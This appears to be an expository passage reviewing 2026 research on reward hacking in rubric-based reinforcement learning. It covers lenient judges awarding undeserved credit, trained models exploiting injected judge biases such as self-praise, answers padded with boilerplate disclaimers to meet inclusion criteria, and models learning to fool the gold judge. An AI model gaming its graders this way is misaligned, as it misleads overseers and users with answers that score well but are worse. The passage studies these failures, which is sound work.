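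Rubrics also tend to contain repeated criteria. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, had three criteria on the age after which the injury becomes rare. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight, and otherwise the model still earns credit for the same statement. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that chance to one in two. In the main comparisons, block removal scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than removing criteria one by one.

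Almost all of these results come from single training runs. The researchers repeated one setting, the four-billion-weight model on medical questions. Removing half the criteria one by one scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for no removal. None of the medical gains from this method is larger than the difference between those two runs, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from the science results.

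### When the judge is too generous

A model can earn undeserved credit because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To study the judge, they trained the same small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that all three leading models rejected.

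| Questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. A stronger judge greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The clinical conversations in HealthBench gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

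The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted something that was only related to the criterion. For example, a criterion might require a recipe to say that the cook washes the lettuce and cooks the chicken through. These judges might pass a recipe that mentions only the lettuce, one that leaves both steps unstated, or one that recommends general kitchen hygiene.

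Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without outside judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model does what the rubric asks without being shown it. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' score. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop.

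Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to measure the damage from any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, and in six of the eight settings the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score leveled off or fell.

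Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. Features that accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. Phrases of blessing were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful health answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model took at least 460 steps to begin exploiting it on either dataset. The two biases that the model never exploited may have rewarded features it hardly ever produced. That would fit the earlier finding that scoring mistakes about very rare outputs do little harm. An AI agent that read only the training logs located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average.

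Training with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Both runs used the same rubrics, so the 11.3-point difference comes from the judge. A biased judge can therefore make a useful rubric harmful. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges do this, because a large, consistent bonus for one feature is cruder than most natural biases.

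One way to reduce such errors is to give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for tasks that combine pictures and text. If a criterion concerns a value such as a number, a time or a position in a picture, a language model copies the value from the answer and a fixed program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake. In the paper's test set, this method could check about 61% of the criteria, and a judge model handled the rest.

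A test on ordinary answers would not have shown the program's benefit, because scoring was about 95% accurate with or without it. On answers built to expose mistakes, the rate of wrongful credit was higher without the program. It rose from 11.5% to 15.1% for answers that never reached a conclusion, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for answers designed to fool the scoring model.

Even with the program, the scoring model wrongly credited 18% of the deceptive answers, because it still had to read the values correctly. A program could likewise compare a burrito's reported weight with a limit, but it couldn't tell whether someone had misreported the weight. Yu and colleagues tested the approach only on tasks with pictures.

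### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three leading models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without one.

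| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that required an answer to be verifiably correct or to avoid a fault. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria on correctness and faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Shan and Shao give the example of a criterion that requires an answer to recommend consulting a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding the same sentence to every answer, without assessing the patient's safety.

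Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. The trained model's answers resemble the fooling images covered in baseball stitching. The answers had many of the features that distinguish good answers, but lacked the accuracy and focus that make an answer useful.

Judges without a rubric are biased too, often toward long answers, but here they preferred the starting model's shorter answers, so a preference for length can't explain the result. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they observed these changes together and did not test whether the balance of criteria caused them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair a rubric's defects before training, and developers could combine this method with random removal.

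### Adding up the points

Some apparent gaps in a rubric may come from how developers combine its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the usual weighted sum lets a model make up for missing the most important point by covering easier ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians had agreed on and training had not used. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in unnecessary text.

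The researchers then put the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each of two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, improving any of these rates by one percentage point adds the same expected reward. With grouping, a one-point improvement on the hard criterion raises the chance of meeting all three by 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 points, which is nine times the 0.09 points (0.9 × 0.1) gained from the same improvement on an easy one.

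| Training reward | Physicians' agreed criteria | Criteria for each question |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the wording unchanged, grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, and a single overall score recovered nearly 40%. An overall score also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. Shorter answers made almost no difference, so length alone was not the main problem. Every method still left the model well below its starting point.

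Training against a rubric made science answers worse but improved writing. Science answers lost 11.2 points with a weighted sum of the criteria. Combining the same criteria in other ways recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while rewriting the criteria as groups recovered 7.5. Writing gained 16.0 points with the ordinary weighted sum, and the researchers can't yet fully explain why.

One result in the same study favors learning from examples. When the researchers trained the model to imitate sample answers released with the medical rubrics, its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3. But a larger model trained to imitate science answers lost 12 points on a difficult science test, while the one trained with a weighted sum gained 7.

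### How much of the failure belongs to the rule?

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of the judge's share of the decline in quality. Across their four main training runs, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. By this measure, the weak judge accounted for more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The strong judge also gave some undeserved credit, so the rest of the decline isn't all due to the rubric.

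This estimate can't simply be added to the third of the medical loss that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes to adding up points. The two studies used different models, judges and measures, and the causes interact. For example, a careless judge can award credit for meeting only one part of a criterion that has several.

Both estimates also treat stronger judges' verdicts as the gold score, but strong judges can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong judges compared science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 90.3%. On medical questions, both favored the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons, respectively. The evidence that quality declined is therefore stronger in medicine than in science.

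These rubrics also differ from a rule like "safe for a person to eat" because they are long lists, often written by language models, that mostly reward an answer for including things. The results are strong evidence against adding up such lists and having a judge that uses little compute apply them, but weaker evidence against a short rule that forbids something, since a model can't satisfy "contains no ricin" by adding text.

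But a short prohibition would depend even more on the judge. A judge can find a disclaimer just by reading the answer, but has to know medicine to spot a false medical claim. Judging "safe to eat" is closer to spotting a false medical claim, and criteria of that kind did not improve under training.

### Comparing rubrics with preference-trained rewards

To find out whether stated rules hold up better than scores learned from people's preferences, researchers would need to train the same model against each and compare gold scores at equal optimization pressure, for example at the same KL divergence from the starting model. No published study appears to have done this. Equal pressure matters because a reward that barely changes the model can't do much harm, whatever form it takes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a KL penalty strong enough to restore the score on the physicians' criteria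 also stopped the model from learning.

Existing comparisons also tend to use unequal judges, as when Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics with a small reward model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which tests rubrics on images, has a similar problem. On one large test, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric agreed with people's preferences 78.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the best reward model trained on preferences. Gemini agreed 76.6% of the time without a rubric, so the rubric added only 1.7 points. Accuracy on fixed pairs of images is also an imperfect guide to what happens during training.

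Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some of the smaller judges received a rubric that the gold judge had written for each question. For a judge with 14 billion weights, the rubrics raised agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement.

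That improvement did not prevent over-optimization. With or without rubrics, language models trained against these judges earned high scores from them but did poorly with the gold judge. Both kinds of judge had learned from the same gold scores, so the experiment tested adding a rubric to a learned judge, not replacing learned preferences with a rule. Models trained against judges that reasoned at length before scoring earned much higher gold scores, but Liu and colleagues found that these models had learned to fool the gold judge as well.
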